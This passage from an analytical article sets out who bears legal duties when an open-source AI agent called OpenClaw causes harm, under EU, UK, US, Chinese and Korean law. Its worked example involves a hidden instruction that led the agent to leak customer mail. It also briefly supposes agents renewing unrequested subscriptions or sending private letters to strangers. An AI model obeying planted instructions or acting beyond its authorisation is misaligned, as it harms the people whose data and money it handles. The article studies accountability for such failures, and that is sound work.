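The foundation's published advisories and its work with Trail of Bits suggest that it already does much of this. Article 24 does not require the foundation to turn the sandbox on, because the rule on secure defaults applies to manufacturers. If the foundation profited from ClawHub, for example by charging publishers, it could lose its lighter treatment.

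A company that sells OpenClaw under its own name is a manufacturer, even if volunteers wrote almost all the code. It must check the free components it uses, report any flaws it finds in them to the maintainers and, where appropriate, share its fixes. These duties could benefit every OpenClaw user, including those who use it for free.

Hosted versions are harder to classify. The Act covers remote services that a product needs to function, such as the servers behind a phone app. A hosted agent that customers use only through a website may count as a cloud service. The EU's NIS2 Directive applies to medium-sized and larger cloud providers, so a small company that hosts agents could fall outside both laws but still be a processor under the GDPR.

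### Reporting since September 2026

Since 11 September, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The notices go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. For severe incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month later. Manufacturers must also inform affected users. The duty applies to products already on the market as well as new ones.

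Stewards probably do not have to report until 11 December 2027, when Article 24, which extends the reporting duty to them, begins to apply. The Act's introductory text refers to reporting from September 2026 without distinguishing stewards from manufacturers, but only the articles are binding.

In the example, the firm took the free version directly from the project, so no manufacturer has a duty under the Cyber Resilience Act to report the leak. The firm is only a user under the Act and may report voluntarily. If it had bought a packaged version, the seller would have to decide whether the hidden instruction exploited a vulnerability. OpenClaw's security policy has treated prompt injection alone as out of scope, but the Act defines a vulnerability as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. A seller who relied on the project's narrower definition could fail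 to file a report that the law requires.

This duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that an attacker has used a flaw. Few of OpenClaw's published flaws would have triggered it, because such evidence is rare for OpenClaw.

| Party | GDPR | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | No duties for the firm's data | Normally none | None for code in someone else's project |
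| OpenClaw Foundation | No duties for the firm's data | Unclear for transparency | Probably a steward, without fines |
| Company selling a hosted version | Usually a processor | Probably a provider | Depends on how it supplies the service |
| Firm running its own copy | Controller | Deployer, possibly also a provider | User, unless it supplies a modified version to others |
| Private user | Exempt for household activities | Exempt from deployers' duties for personal use | User |

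### Compensation for harm

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly covers software. Injured people will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A missing security update can count as a defect.

The Directive excludes free software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for it. The Directive covers injury, damage to private property and the destruction of private data, so it might help someone whose paid agent erased their family photos. It would do little for customers whose messages leaked from a firm's mailbox. They would normally rely on the GDPR.

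The Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. Claims that the two existing laws don't cover therefore depend largely on national law, under which a customer may have to prove that somebody was at fault.

### Binding rules outside the EU

General laws apply to an agent's owner in other countries too. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's main duties after leaving the EU, so a British firm in the same position would also have to secure its mail and report the breach.

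The United States has no general federal privacy law. Every state requires organisations to notify people of some data breaches, but most of these laws cover only particular kinds of data, such as social security and bank account numbers, so a leak of ordinary customer correspondence might not require notice in every state. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include a false promise to keep customers' mail secure.

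Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI cannot avoid liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that someone else was at fault or that the harm was unforeseeable. In the leak case, the law would stop the firm from blaming the agent, but a court would still have to decide how much responsibility belonged to the developers.

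The E-SIGN Act of 2000, a federal law, affects agents that buy things. Under the act, a contract can be valid even if an electronic agent made it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person concerned. If OpenAI's invoice agent renewed a subscription that nobody had asked for, the firm might have to pay.

China's Personal Information Protection Law requires organisations to protect personal data and respond to leaks, but it exempts personal and family affairs. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI services are also binding, but they do not cover organisations that use the technology internally without offering it to the public. A 2021 rule gives providers of network products two days to report a vulnerability to the industry ministry. It applies whether or not attackers have used the flaw, so it is much broader than the EU's reporting duty.

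South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users in advance when a product or service uses generative AI or AI with a high impact on people. This requirement resembles the EU's transparency duty and would not have prevented the leak either.

### Who should be responsible

The main argument for placing more duties on developers is that they choose the defaults. One decision by the OpenClaw Foundation affects every new installation, while owners can protect only their own. An owner who never opened the settings also arguably did not choose to let the agent run commands without approval.

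But the foundation cannot see that a firm has connected a customer mailbox, and it has no control over the firm's copy of the software. Making the foundation pay for every leak would hold it responsible for the firm's decisions.

Liability would be even worse for individual volunteers. Someone who fixes a bug for free cannot sensibly risk being sued by any of millions of users. Many would stop contributing, including people who fix security flaws. The MIT licence disclaims liability for this reason, although a licence cannot override every national law. Strict rules might also push development towards anonymous copies, which would be harder to regulate.

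The EU largely divides duties according to these differences. Companies that make money from the software have the most duties, and a firm that uses it with customers' data has to protect that data. Protection is weakest when someone runs a free copy on a private computer. That person is exempt from the GDPR and most of the AI Act, and the foundation has no duty to provide secure defaults. If the agent sends a friend's private letters to a stranger, there may be no one who had a clear legal duty to prevent it.

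A limited duty on large stewards would narrow this gap. The law could require an organisation such as the OpenClaw Foundation to ship its main version with secure defaults or publish its reasons for not doing so. Owners could still change the settings and would be responsible for the result. Individual contributors and small projects would have no new duties.

This would take the foundation some work, and regulators would have to decide what "secure" means for a program that is useful because of its access. They could start with testable settings, such as file limits. The Cyber Resilience Act already lets the Commission set up voluntary security attestations for free software, which users or companies can pay for. Companies that earn money from OpenClaw could therefore fund the testing instead of volunteers.
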